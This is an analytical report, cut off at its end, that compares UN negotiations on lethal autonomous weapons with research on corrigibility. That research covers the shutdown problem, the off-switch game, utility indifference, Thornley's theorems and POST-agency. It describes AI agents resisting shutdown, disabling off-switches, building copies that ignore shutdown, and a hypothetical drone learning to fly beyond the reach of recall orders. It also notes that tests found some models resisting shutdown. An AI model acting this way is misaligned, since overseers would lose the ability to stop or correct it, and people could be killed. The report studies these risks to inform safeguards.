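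Under this exclusion, a drone that a commander sends after one identified truck is not a LAWS for that attack, so none of the measures on deactivation or self-modification apply to it. They do apply if the commander sends the same drone after any truck of that type. Yet any tendency of its software to ignore a recall order, the kind of problem that shutdown research studies, could be the same on both missions.

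Sari criticizes the wording on components. Earlier drafts described them as "functionally integrated", which suggested that a component belonged to the weapon system only if the weapon needed it to operate. A military weather station that supplies a missile battery with data would fall outside that definition, because the battery can fire without it. The new wording, "operating together", is looser. In a network of sensors, analytical software and weapons, the parts that identify and engage a target may change from one attack to the next, so nobody can be sure in advance which parts make up the LAWS. Some components could then need a legal review as part of a weapon. Sari doubts In den Bosch's earlier statement that the new wording means the same as the old.

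The looser wording might let a rule on LAWS cover decision-making software as well as the aircraft that carry the explosives. An AI model that picks targets for a group of drones is not a weapon, but it could be one of the components operating together with them.

Even so, paragraph 25 does not distinguish weapons by whether they learn or whether people can stop them. Those questions arise only in the prohibitions and measures, which delegates were still rewriting in the last days of the session.

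### Which prohibitions the GGE kept

On 3 September Russia asked the group to replace "It is prohibited" with "must not be used". Russia called the change stylistic, and in den Bosch agreed that it would not substantially alter the meaning. Norway, Switzerland, Cuba, Austria, Panama and Peru defended the original, mainly because it showed more clearly that the elements have a prohibited tier, according to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon. The group probably accepted the change, because Türkiye's closing statement the next day listed paragraphs 31 and 32, which had held the first two prohibitions, among the paragraphs that use the word "must".

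The United States wanted larger changes to two prohibitions, one on effects that people cannot anticipate and limit and the other on attacks against civilians. It had technical concerns about both and thought they overlapped with the paragraphs on either side. The paragraph on legal reviews was number 38 on 3 September but number 37 in Türkiye's statement, so the group evidently dropped or merged at least one paragraph in this part of the text overnight.

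In den Bosch had already removed the provision on manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling and transferring unlawful LAWS. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained on the morning of 3 September that some delegations, which he did not name, could not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already have. Germany, Austria, Brazil, Ireland and several others regretted the deletion but did not block the text because of it.

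Without the deleted provision, the prohibitions apply mainly to the use of a weapon, whereas AI safety researchers who work on shutdown try to influence how a system is built, before anyone depends on it. A state could develop and stockpile LAWS that it would never be allowed to use, and find out only in a war how they respond to a recall order.

Opponents of the agreed prohibitions seem to have conceded little by accepting them. A week after joining the consensus, Russia told the preparatory meeting that its position was unchanged and that it saw no case for new prohibitions. These positions are consistent if the prohibitions in the report only restate existing law. Türkiye gave that reading before the adoption, saying it understood every "must" in the text as reflecting obligations that a state already has, and the elements as a whole as creating no new ones.

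### Which control measures the GGE kept

The phrase "human judgement and control" also changed. By the final session it no longer included the words "context-appropriate", and on 1 September Robert in den Bosch proposed reversing the order to "control and human judgement". The United States welcomed the reversal because the group had never agreed on the term "human control" and weapons have used automated controls for decades. Pakistan objected that the new order could suggest that a machine might control itself. Ireland was willing to accept it if the text also required people to keep the ability to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system".

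Ireland's proposal would have brought the text much closer to a general requirement that people can intervene. Singapore answered that an air defence system may have only seconds to respond to a threat, too little time for a human to step in. Finland and Germany asked the group to delete the words "throughout the operation of the system", which could imply constant oversight. Cuba wanted the same paragraph to mention an effective capacity for human "intervention, correction or deactivation". This was the proposal that week closest to the researchers' idea of a system that accepts correction as well as shutdown. The reversed order prevailed, judging by how both in den Bosch and Türkiye described the final text.

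The delegates also disagreed about whether the measures were requirements or examples. Egypt, Ireland, Pakistan and the ICRC wanted states to apply all of them. The ICRC pointed out that the measures were already very general, with no maximum area or duration. The United States, Israel, South Korea, Australia, Canada and India regarded them as options that depend on the circumstances. To resolve this, In den Bosch introduced the list without a verb such as "must" or "should". Norway called this "quite clever" because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. Stop Killer Robots warned that governments could read the measures in the draft of 3 September as an optional menu.

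The table shows what happened to each of the five measures.

| Measure in December 2025 | Outcome in 2026 | Who wanted a change |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible chain of command and human legal assessment | Kept in the 3 September draft, but split into two measures | Israel and Russia wanted only the chain of command; China wanted to keep the legal assessment but shorten its description |
| Limits on targets, duration, area and number of engagements | Weakened: the Chair took out the number of engagements on 1 September | Türkiye, Spain and Italy, among others, supported this |
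| No significant change to mission parameters without a human | Survived as paragraph 36(d) | The United States, China and Israel objected to it |
| Timely deactivation and/or self-destruction | Still in the draft on 1 September; survival at adoption unconfirmed | The United States, China and India wanted looser wording |
| Defined perimeter and military objects only | Deleted before the final session | Not identified |

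Removing the limit on the number of engagements was a substantive change. Egypt described the limit as one of the few safeguards in the text that anyone could count and verify. Norway said that if a weapon needs a new authorisation after a certain number of attacks, its behaviour is more likely to stay close to what the commander intended. Czechia replied that a system defending against many incoming threats may have to engage many of them very quickly, so the number alone is a poor sign of whether the use is lawful.

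The measure on self-modification survived strong opposition. By 1 September it required that a LAWS could not substantially modify its mission parameters unless a human carried out or authorised the change. China feared that this would amount to constant human control and rule out reliable authorisation in advance. Israel wanted to forbid only modifications that would violate IHL, whether or not a human approved them. Italy defended the measure because it would limit AI systems that keep learning after activation.

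Other delegations also questioned this wording. Belgium pointed out that "a human" could be anyone, including a manufacturer's employee who approves a change the weapon has proposed, and asked that the text specify a person operating the system. India asked what distinguishes a substantial modification from any other. New Zealand suggested "materially" instead, to cover small changes with real effects, and in den Bosch's draft of 3 September used "material". Türkiye's closing statement confirms that paragraph 36(d) of the text contained a measure on mission parameters, and adds Türkiye's own understanding of what the measure allows.

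### Did the deactivation clause survive?

On 1 September the draft still contained a measure enabling people to deactivate or neutralise a LAWS in a timely manner. Spain, Italy, the United Arab Emirates and the ICRC supported it, and Russia could accept it as it stood. The ICRC added that the measure required only that users be able to deactivate the weapon, not that they do so.

The United States objected to the word "timely", because IHL does not set abstract time limits on how long a weapon may operate. Borrowing from the CCW's rules on mines, it proposed instead that states take feasible measures to switch off or neutralise a LAWS once it no longer serves its military purpose. A separate US proposal would have added feasible measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement. China wanted developers to build in deactivation and self-destruction capabilities "as needed". India said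 deactivating a LAWS may not always be possible, let alone in time.

Each of these proposals would have left more weapons without a usable means of stopping them. Under the US version of the clause, a state would not have needed the ability to switch off a drone until the drone had finished its task, although the second US proposal would have covered some earlier interventions. China's version would have let each developer decide whether the ability was needed at all.

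The measure probably remained in some form in the draft of 3 September. That morning, In den Bosch went through the changes to the list without saying that the measure had been removed. In their first reactions, delegates complained about losing the manufacturing provision and a requirement that LAWS be explainable, but not about deactivation. That evening, however, the group took the whole package on human control into informal talks.

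The statements made before adoption do not establish what the group finally agreed. Türkiye's reference to paragraph 36(d) does not show whether the deactivation measure was kept, because that measure had always come after the one on mission parameters, and the group could have kept, reworded or deleted it without changing the letter (d). In den Bosch's summary for the preparatory meeting mentions "relevant measures" for control without listing them. It is therefore unconfirmed whether the clause survived, and citing timely deactivation as agreed language would require checking paragraph 36 of the final report, which UNODA lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

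## What do researchers mean by corrigibility and the off-switch problem?

Researchers who study corrigibility assume that a machine already has the kind of off switch the GGE's deactivation clause called for, and ask whether the machine would plan to interfere with it. The question doesn't arise for MuZero, a game-playing program made by the AI company DeepMind, which the philosopher Elliott Thornley uses as an example in *The Shutdown Problem*. MuZero can't foresee that people might shut it down and has no way to prevent them, so whether it shuts down depends only on what they want. The question does arise for an agent (a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal) that can foresee its own shutdown and disable the switch. Researchers often write that such an agent "wants" or "prefers" something. Thornley uses these words as shorthand for how the agent behaves, and the mathematics doesn't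 depend on whether it has feelings.

### Why staying switched on helps with almost any goal

A system that keeps a hospital supplied with power has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't supply power once it is off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same point about a robot sent to fetch coffee, which can't fetch it if it is "dead". *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) points out that an agent that maximises some goal will usually achieve more of that goal if it keeps pursuing it. The agent therefore also has a reason to stop its programmers from replacing the goal, even if it knows that they meant to give it a different one.

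*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains a formal version of the argument that Turner and colleagues published in 2021. An agent's first move takes it into a room on the left, a room on the right, or a shutdown state that it can never leave. The rooms lead to further states. If rewards are assigned to the states at random, the highest will usually be in or beyond one of the rooms, because more states are there. For most reward functions, then, the best policy for an agent that cares about the long run is to avoid shutdown.

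This counts possible goals, and doesn't establish which goals training will produce. Krakovna and Kramar tried to address this in 2023 by assuming that a trained agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. If a reward function favours shutdown in some new situation, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to produces another function that fits the training just as well. For a patient enough agent, this new function favours staying on. At most half of the functions can then favour shutdown, and the share falls as the agent gets more options.

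Thorstad (2026) rejects the assumption in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, arguing that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one merely because its training included no albino snakes. Thorstad also objects to the informal argument because an agent may have several goals. If one of them is to respect people's preferences, resisting shutdown could damage that goal while serving another.

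These are good objections to the claim that nearly every capable system will resist. But Thorstad is arguing against a stronger conclusion, that systems would resist shutdown even when continuing to operate would cause an existential catastrophe. Tests have found that some leading models resist shutdown in some situations, and Thorstad doesn't expect critics to dispute this. This weaker claim is enough to justify the comparison with diplomatic criteria, because a weapon that ignores a recall order could kill people without threatening humanity.

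### The 2015 conditions

Soares and colleagues gave corrigibility its standard definition. A corrigible agent meets at least four conditions:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the fault.
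- It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

Under the fourth condition, a corrigible agent may build other agents only if they are corrigible too. Otherwise it could obey every shutdown order while a copy kept running elsewhere.

Soares and colleagues then studied a small part of the problem, an agent with a shutdown button. They wanted the agent to shut down when someone presses the button and to have no incentive to prevent or cause a press. Any agents it creates should also obey shutdown commands, and the agent should otherwise pursue its normal goal. An incentive to cause a press is a problem because an agent that cannot reach the button itself may deliberately do something harmful to make people press it.

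Soares and colleagues thought that adding penalties for deception and for blocking the button was a generally unsatisfactory way to get all this. A penalty for deception gives the agent a reason to look for ways of influencing people that the penalty doesn't define as deception. They compared adding such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread. They wanted an agent that never has an incentive to resist, whereas a penalty leaves the incentive in place and is meant to outweigh it.

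### Why indifference to the button falls short

Suppose an agent expects 10 units of value from continuing its task, and its designers reward it with 4 for shutting down. It would then give up as much as 6 to avoid an otherwise certain press of its off switch. If the designers raise the reward to 15, it would give up as much as 5 to cause a press. Only a reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives, and the required reward changes whenever the agent expects more or less value from continuing.

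Stuart Armstrong, one of the 2015 paper's co-authors, had proposed a way of keeping the two sides equal, called utility indifference. Write U_N for the agent's normal goal and U_S for a goal that rewards shutting down. The agent maximises U_N if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, it maximises U_S plus a compensation f, which depends on the action a that it took beforehand:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

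E stands for the expected value, the average weighted by probability. In the example above, f is 10 − 4 = 6, so the agent expects 10 whether or not anyone presses the button. It will shut down on command, and it will not give up any value to make a press more or less likely.

The method fails when the agent builds other systems, because it gives the agent no reason to make them obey a shutdown command. For example, the agent might be writing software for heavy machinery. It can make the machinery halt on a shutdown command, but this takes a little extra work and lowers the value of the project from 10 to 9. Without the feature, a shutdown would leave the machinery running, which U_S scores at −1,000. The compensation then rises to 1,010 and cancels the whole loss. The agent therefore expects 10 without the feature and 9 with it, so it leaves the feature out. Soares and colleagues proved that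 this happens however little value the agent gains by omitting the feature and however bad the result after shutdown.

Utility indifference can also give the agent a reason to press its own shutdown button. In another of their examples, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected value without a press is 10, and the compensation raises the value with a press to 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, acting as if arranging its own shutdown after tails would prevent the coin from landing tails.

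### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, took a different approach. Their robot tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is, and it treats a press of the switch as evidence. It has a plan whose value to the human, U, may be positive or negative. The human knows U, and the robot knows only how likely each value is. The robot has three choices:

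- It can act at once, bypassing the human, which yields E[U].
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the plan and wait. A rational human lets it proceed if U is positive and switches it off if U is negative, which yields E[max(U, 0)].

max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, so its average is never less than E[U] or 0. Waiting is therefore at least as good as either alternative, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

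Suppose the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Then:

- Acting yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- Switching off yields 0.
- Deferring yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot does better by deferring because the human's choice gives it information about whether its plan is good. If the switch were just as likely to be pressed when the plan was good as when it was bad, the robot would gain nothing by leaving it enabled.

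But suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Deferring then yields 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.4 × (−20) × e, or 6 − 14e. This is more than 0 only if e is below 3/7, or about 43%. If e is higher, the robot does better to switch itself off, which is at least safe.

A more confident robot fails more dangerously. In the table, the payoffs stay at +10 and −20, and only the probability that the plan is good changes.

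| Probability that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Deferring stops paying when e reaches | What the robot then does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 − 14e | about 43% | Switches itself off |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 − 11e | about 18% | Acts without the human |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | about 2% | Acts without the human |
| 1 | 10 | 10 − 10e | any error at all | Acts without the human |

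Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the lower rows with a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not give the toddler an off switch. By the same logic, a drone would ignore its operator if its software assigned high confidence to a target and rated the operator's judgement as poor.

*The Off-Switch Game* assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's uncertainty about a plan's value follows a bell curve, its incentive to defer to the human grows with that uncertainty and with how closely the human's choices track the plan's value. The incentive shrinks as the plan's expected value moves further from zero in either direction. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues' *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to any pattern of belief and error, and showed that the robot's choice depends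 on only five statistics.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that knows nothing about what people want is useless. The model also assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the switch. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself.

Garber and colleagues showed in 2025 that when the human and the machine see different things, giving the human more information can make the machine less likely to wait (described in Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, 2025). Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) proves that a learner of this kind will shut down when it should, but only under conditions such as the human never asking for shutdown needlessly.

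### When the machine is wrong about what it is unsure of

In the off-switch game, the robot is uncertain about U, but the values it considers possible include the true one, and it assigns them accurate probabilities. Soares and colleagues had already doubted that uncertainty would be enough to make an agent accept shutdown. If programmers told an agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction and left it to find out what satisfies them, it might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people.

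*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) turns this worry into a series of games. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game. In the first game, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. One machine in ten has a sign error in its code, so it scores the −50 outcome as +54. The faulty machine is still uncertain which case it is in, but it scores the risky action above the safe one in both, so nothing the human says can change its choice.

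The faulty machine meets the bad case 5% of the time, which lowers the human's expected payoff by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected payoff is negative whatever orders the human gives.

Adding a shutdown option does not help, because the faulty machine has no incentive to use it. Similarly, a robot in the simpler game above that mistook the −20 for +20 would see no benefit in deferring to the human. It would expect a sensible human never to press the switch, and would treat any press as a mistake.

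Carey then hard-coded the machine to shut down when told to. The human could now order the safe action, and order a shutdown if the machine disobeyed, which gave an expected value of 0.9. But if the faulty machine could take a route on which the switch did not work, it did, and the losses returned. Under utility indifference, the machine avoided the switch if this brought even a trivial gain, but not if it brought even a trivial loss.

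This objection is serious because people most need an off switch when they have specified another part of the system wrongly. Carey concluded that shutdown should depend on a small module that is simple enough to verify and works even if the rest of the system has large errors. The machine must also have no incentive to remove the module and some small incentive to keep it. An arms manufacturer could probably build the module but might not think to check the machine's incentives.

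### Thornley's theorems

The designs so far all use agents that maximise a numerical score. Thornley proved that much weaker assumptions are enough to cause the same problem. In his setting, the agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent it from being pressed, or try to get it pressed.

According to the First Theorem, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press. If it prefers what would follow a press, it will try to cause one. The theorem rests on six conditions, most of which would be hard to give up in a useful agent. For example, the agent looks at least one step ahead, and if it prefers one outcome to another, it also prefers a higher chance of the better one. The most debatable condition is that the agent does not care about the act of tampering in itself.

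An agent with no preference about the button would escape this result, but the Second Theorem shows why such agents are rare. Imagine an agent that discovers facts and can have a short or long life, finding zero to five facts in either. That makes 36 pairs of one short life and one long life. To be useful, the agent should prefer more facts to fewer among lives of the same length. Suppose its preferences are also complete, meaning that for any two options, it either prefers one or values them equally. Each short life can then equal at most one long life in value, so the agent lacks a preference in at most 6 pairs and has one in at least 30. In each of those pairs where it has a preference, it has a reason to influence when it shuts down.

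The Third Theorem concerns patience, the willingness to accept less now for more later. Even a minimally patient agent will in some cases accept a loss at an early step to influence the button at a later one, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up. The time and energy needed for tampering therefore won't always deter it. Since useful agents have to plan ahead, Thornley sees a worrying trade-off between patience and the ability to shut an agent down.

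Thorstad replies that the theorems describe an agent nobody has asked to shut down. A dog may prefer to eat something disgusting and still drop it when its owner says so. A shutdown request is also evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and an agent that cares about human preferences may want to obey it. This is right about well-designed agents, but it relies on the agent either interpreting the request correctly or valuing obedience for its own sake. Carey's faulty machine misinterprets the request. Thornley doubts that engineers can confirm that an agent values obedience, because tampering is a complicated concept and nobody can yet inspect a trained system well enough to know what it learned.

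### Agents with no preference about when they stop

Thornley proposes to give up the theorems' completeness condition. People's preferences are often incomplete. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. If they valued pistachio and mint exactly equally, they would prefer mint with chips to pistachio.

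*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes designing AI agents that have preferences between many pairs of lives of the same length, but none between lives of different lengths, however much better one of them is. Thornley argues that, together with some other conditions, this leads an agent to act as if it were certain that it could not affect when it shuts down. The agent would work hard in the time it had but give up nothing to get more, so even one that cared only about making paperclips would let people switch it off.

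Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards shutdownable agents*, tried to train this behaviour into four language models by giving them less reward when they repeatedly chose the same length of life. In one test question, a model is writing a legal summary. It has a 65% chance of being shut down early with a summary that scores 3, and a 35% chance of being shut down late with one that scores 9. It can change these chances to 25% and 75% by giving up two points in either case. That would raise the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but an agent of Thornley's kind should refuse because its summary would score lower at each length.

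Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the training reduced by 5 to 20 percentage points the share of answers in which the model gave something up to influence shutdown. This is encouraging, but the reduction was partial, and the models were choosing between options described in text, with no real switch to tamper with.

The design also has a drawback, which Thorstad illustrates with an agent that can collect coins for two steps, or for five if it presses a button that delays shutdown. A conventional agent presses the button, but one trained to be neutral does so only some of the time, even if the longer run offers vastly more coins. Cullen and colleagues accept this and measure usefulness relative to the length of run the agent chose. Rewarding the total score instead would teach the agent to prefer longer runs.

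### Ranking obedience above the task

Nayebi keeps numerical scores but uses several of them. A single reward, Nayebi proves, cannot satisfy all five of the 2015 requirements in every environment that contains an off action, a way of tampering with the reward, and catastrophes that the reward wrongly scores as good. So the agent has five aims, in order of priority:

1. Wait for human approval.
2. Keep the off switch usable.
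3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid irreversible effects.
5. Do the task.

The gaps between the weights are large enough that doing the task better can never make up for failing to wait, lying, or causing irreversible effects.

In a one-step version of the off-switch game, Nayebi proves that the best policy for this agent is always to wait for the human. Unlike the robot in the original game, it waits even if the human often makes mistakes, so it would defer to the toddler in the car. This makes it more corrigible but not necessarily more useful, because Nayebi shows that being corrigible and benefiting people are logically independent. The paper guarantees a benefit only if the human reliably stops plans that look harmful.

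The guarantee for longer tasks holds only for very impatient agents. It requires each safety margin to be larger than 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by the task's largest possible value, and γ is the value the agent puts on a reward one step later, as a fraction of the value it puts on the same reward now. The smallest margin can't exceed the weight of the fourth aim, which is less than a quarter of M, so γ must be below 1/9. An agent that discounts the next step by almost 90% hardly plans at all, so the proof avoids Thornley's trade-off only by assuming almost no patience.

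Nayebi has the agent copy its five aims into any system it creates. But if an attacker may have altered an agent, no general procedure can decide whether it will ever break the rules, because such a procedure would solve the halting problem. That problem is to predict whether any given program will stop, and it is provably unsolvable. Checking an agent's behaviour over a limited number of steps is still feasible.

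Other proposals change what the agent aims for. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, trains the agent on a prediction of the reward it would receive if it could prevent changes to its goals without penalty. The agent then gains nothing by actually preventing them, provided that it considers only the immediate reward. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives shutdown commands absolute priority over every other task. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of this research, giving shutdown this priority works only if the surrounding infrastructure can handle the system's move to a safe state. Soares and colleagues had a similar concern about an agent that receives a shutdown signal halfway through constructing a building. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a safe shutdown for an armed drone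 in flight.

In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Goldstein and Robinson instead propose making shutdown the agent's goal, so that a system that learns to escape human control will use its freedom to turn itself off. They argue that the danger of it manipulating people into shutting it down is not so serious. In Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), the off button lies outside an inner sandbox but within an outer one, so an AI that breaks out of the inner sandbox should turn itself off before it can break out of the outer one. This requires, among other things, that the AI does not gain the ability to escape both sandboxes at once, and that developers do not simply carry on after the shutdown has warned them.

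*The Law of Stop* concludes that nobody can guarantee a stop from inside the agent, and that regulators should rely on permissions and external barriers. The theorems do not quite prove this, because they show only that agents meeting certain conditions will tamper with the off-switch, and Thornley uses them to look for agents that do not meet those conditions. But no proposal so far combines a proof, competence at long tasks and a demonstration in a capable system, so external barriers are a sensible precaution.

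### What corrigibility demands

Researchers do not all include the same requirements. Thornley's shutdown problem, for instance, leaves out repairing the button and accepting changes to the agent's design. In the fuller sense, which the comparisons with diplomatic criteria need, a corrigible system:

1. shuts down when its authorised overseers tell it to, and lets them change its goals or design;
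2. does not prevent, evade or delay their orders;
3. does not seek or provoke its own shutdown;
4. does not deceive or manipulate its overseers;
5. keeps the shutdown mechanism working, and repairs or reports any fault in it;
6. passes these properties on to later versions of itself and to any system it builds;
7. otherwise does its task competently.

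## Is a weapon that cannot be terminated the same as a system that resists shutdown?

They are different, although a commander watching a screen might be unable to tell them apart. A weapon without a radio cannot be terminated even though it does nothing to resist, while a system that resists shutdown may have a working radio. China's termination criterion covers both, because it depends only on whether there is a way to end the operation. Governments' rules for stopping weapons deal mostly with communication links, timers and distances, and hardly address how a weapon's own software responds to a stop order.

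### How one drone can fail to stop

Suppose a commander sends a drone to search 20 kilometres of road for armoured vehicles. The drone picks one out. The commander then learns that it is an armoured ambulance and sends a recall order. The order can fail in three ways.

| Failure | What happens | What an engineer would change |
|---|---|---|
| No means | The drone has no receiver, or an enemy jams the signal | The radio |
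| No time | The order arrives when the drone is 100 metres away and flying at 50 metres a second, so it hits in two seconds | The speed of the warning, or the point at which the drone commits itself |
| Interference | The order could arrive in time, but the drone's own planning has made it ineffective | The software's goals or training |

A drone could interfere with shutdown without thinking about its own survival. Suppose its developers rewarded the software for completed missions, and recalls ended some practice missions early. The software might come to favour routes behind hills, where orders do not reach it, because missions on those routes more often end in a strike. The log would then show a lost signal. If an engineer mistook this for a radio problem and fitted a stronger receiver, the drone might start to fly lower, where the hills would still block the signal.

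The three failures combine by multiplication. If an order reaches the drone with probability m, arrives early enough with probability t, and takes effect once received in time with probability c, then

chance of stopping = m × t × c

With values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the drone stops about 65% of the time. A perfect radio would raise this only to 72%. The formula also overstates how often the drone stops when it matters, because c is unlikely to be the same in every situation. Commanders send recall orders mainly when they disagree with the software about a target. If the software disregards orders only when it rates a target very highly, it could obey almost every order in an exercise and still disobey many of the orders that matter.

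As worded, the termination criterion covers all three failures, but "no way" is absolute and interference is usually partial. A drone that blocks one recall order in ten can still be terminated the other nine times, so the criterion doesn't cover it. The drone would still fail China's stricter "at any time" test for acceptable weapons and the 2015 corrigibility conditions.

### Shells and torpedoes

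Nobody can call back a shell, or a torpedo without a guidance wire, once it has been fired. According to the automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026), Finland's delegate reminded the GGE on 1 September 2026 that every weapon has a point after which nobody can abort the attack. Used alone, the termination criterion would therefore cover much of the ordinary ammunition that armies already own.

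A dangerous autonomous weapon differs from a shell in how much remains undecided after the point of no return. A shell in the air for 40 seconds lands roughly where the gunner aimed it. Someone may walk into the area in that time, but the shell will not select a different target. A loitering munition with no radio might search for six hours and select its target in the last minute. Being unable to stop the munition matters more because more time passes between launch and impact, and because the weapon selects its target during that time.

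Governments faced a version of this problem long before computers. A Hague Convention of 1907 forbids torpedoes that do not become harmless after missing their target. It also forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. The negotiators accepted that nobody could recall these weapons, and limited how long they stayed dangerous. Ukraine told the GGE that the draft's list of control measures had parallels going back to the 1907 Hague texts.

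Finland drew a more optimistic conclusion from the point of no return, arguing that an autonomous weapon's onboard software can still abort an attack after humans no longer can. This is an advantage over a shell, because a drone that detects a red cross on the roof in its last second could turn away when no operator could have reacted in time.

But such an abort works only if the software recognises the ambulance. In the example above, the drone attacks because it has classified the ambulance as a legitimate target, and the commander's order is meant to correct that mistake. An onboard abort is a good solution when time is short, provided the software classifies objects correctly. It can't replace a human stop order when the software is faulty, which is when that order is most valuable.

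### What the deactivation clause allows

The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 joined timely deactivation and self-acting mechanisms with "and/or", so a state could comply by providing a human command to deactivate the weapon, a self-acting mechanism such as self-destruction, or both.

A self-acting mechanism is a poor substitute for a recall order when the facts change. Suppose the drone has a timer that destroys it after 30 minutes, and the commander discovers the ambulance after ten. A working recall order could save the ambulance, while the timer would only prevent attacks after the 30 minutes are up. The clause doesn't require a short timer, because "timely" describes only deactivation, not the mechanisms listed after it. On a literal reading, a drone that destroys itself after two days would comply.

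Against the other failures, though, a timer can work better than a command. It works when an enemy jams the link, and it doesn't need anyone to notice a problem. It might also work against interference if engineers build it as a separate circuit that the planning software can neither read nor influence, much like the small, separate shutdown module that Carey proposed. The clause does not distinguish this design from one in which the planning software decides when to self-destruct. The second design loses the protection against interference, because the same fault could affect both the attack and the decision to end it.

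Requiring both a termination command and an independent timer would have been much safer than requiring only one of them. A command lets people respond to what they learn, and an independent timer limits the damage if the command fails.

Another gap appears with the shifting networks that Sari described on EJIL: Talk!. An operator could deactivate one drone in time, but the targeting software could still pass the ambulance to another drone as a target. The corrigibility conditions cover this case because they extend to every system that an agent creates or directs. The clause refers only to "LAWS", so its effect depends on what counts as the system.

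By the final session, the wording seems to have moved towards human command. In its statement of 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged the GGE to keep the measure and referred to deactivating or neutralising a weapon, not to self-destruction. China's counter-proposal would have brought self-destruction back, and it remains unconfirmed whether any version survived.

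The United Arab Emirates also valued deactivation as a guarantee for cases where a system departs from its task, its mandate or the legal requirements, which goes beyond the problems of lost links and late warnings. A safety researcher would agree, but would ask whether such a system can still be relied on to accept a deactivation order. The delegates who questioned the measure raised other objections.

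### What the rules on mines already require

The CCW has regulated weapons that outlast their purpose since 1980. Its original Protocol II, on mines and booby traps, barred armies from scattering mines from a distance unless they could accurately record the mines' location or each mine had a mechanism to neutralise it once it no longer served its military purpose. In 1996 the parties adopted a stricter version, Amended Protocol II, which sets numerical limits. The strictest of these apply to anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance, because nobody can fence or map such a minefield properly. Under the protocol's technical annex, manufacturers must design these mines so that:

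- no more than 10% of activated mines fail to destroy themselves within 30 days;
- a backup feature deactivates mines that have not destroyed themselves, so that no more than one activated mine in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

If an army scatters 10,000 of these mines, at most 1,000 should remain intact after a month and at most ten should still work after four months. If the two mechanisms fail independently, a main mechanism that fails 10% of the time needs a backup that fails at most 1% of the time to meet the four-month limit (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001). The backup usually relies on a part that runs out, such as a battery, so it works without a signal or a decision.

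This rule is much more exact than anything in the GGE's drafts, which give no numbers for "timely" or "neutralise". A similar rule for drones might require that no more than one in 1,000 can still attack an hour after its authorised mission ends.

When the United States proposed new wording for the deactivation measure, it borrowed from Article 6(3) of this protocol, which covers scattered mines other than anti-personnel mines, mainly those meant for vehicles. These mines need self-destruction or self-neutralisation only "to the extent feasible", with a backup designed to stop the mine from working once it no longer serves its military purpose, and the numerical limits do not apply to them. The proposal therefore follows the weaker of the protocol's two precedents.

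Neither rule gives anyone a way to stop a mine early. Both are precedents for the self-acting half of the GGE's clause. They suit mines because a mine's behaviour hardly changes while it waits. A drone that searches for targets can do much more harm in an hour than its designers foresaw, so a time limit adequate for a mine may be far too long for a drone.

Amended Protocol II also contains the closest thing in the CCW to a rule about weapons that resist being switched off. Some mines have an anti-handling device, which sets off the mine when somebody tampers with it. The protocol forbids the use of a self-deactivating mine whose anti-handling device can still function after the mine has stopped working. It also forbids the use of mines designed to be set off by the presence of an ordinary mine detector.

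A mine of this kind does interfere with attempts to disable it, but an engineer put the device there on purpose, an inspector can find it by taking the mine apart, and its target is an enemy deminer. The researchers are concerned about interference that no engineer intended, which can arise from planning or training and is directed at the system's own overseers. So the parties to the CCW have shown that they can write a rule about a weapon's resistance to being disabled, at least when that resistance is a physical component, but they have not tried to write one for resistance that emerges from software.

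### The Pentagon's rules

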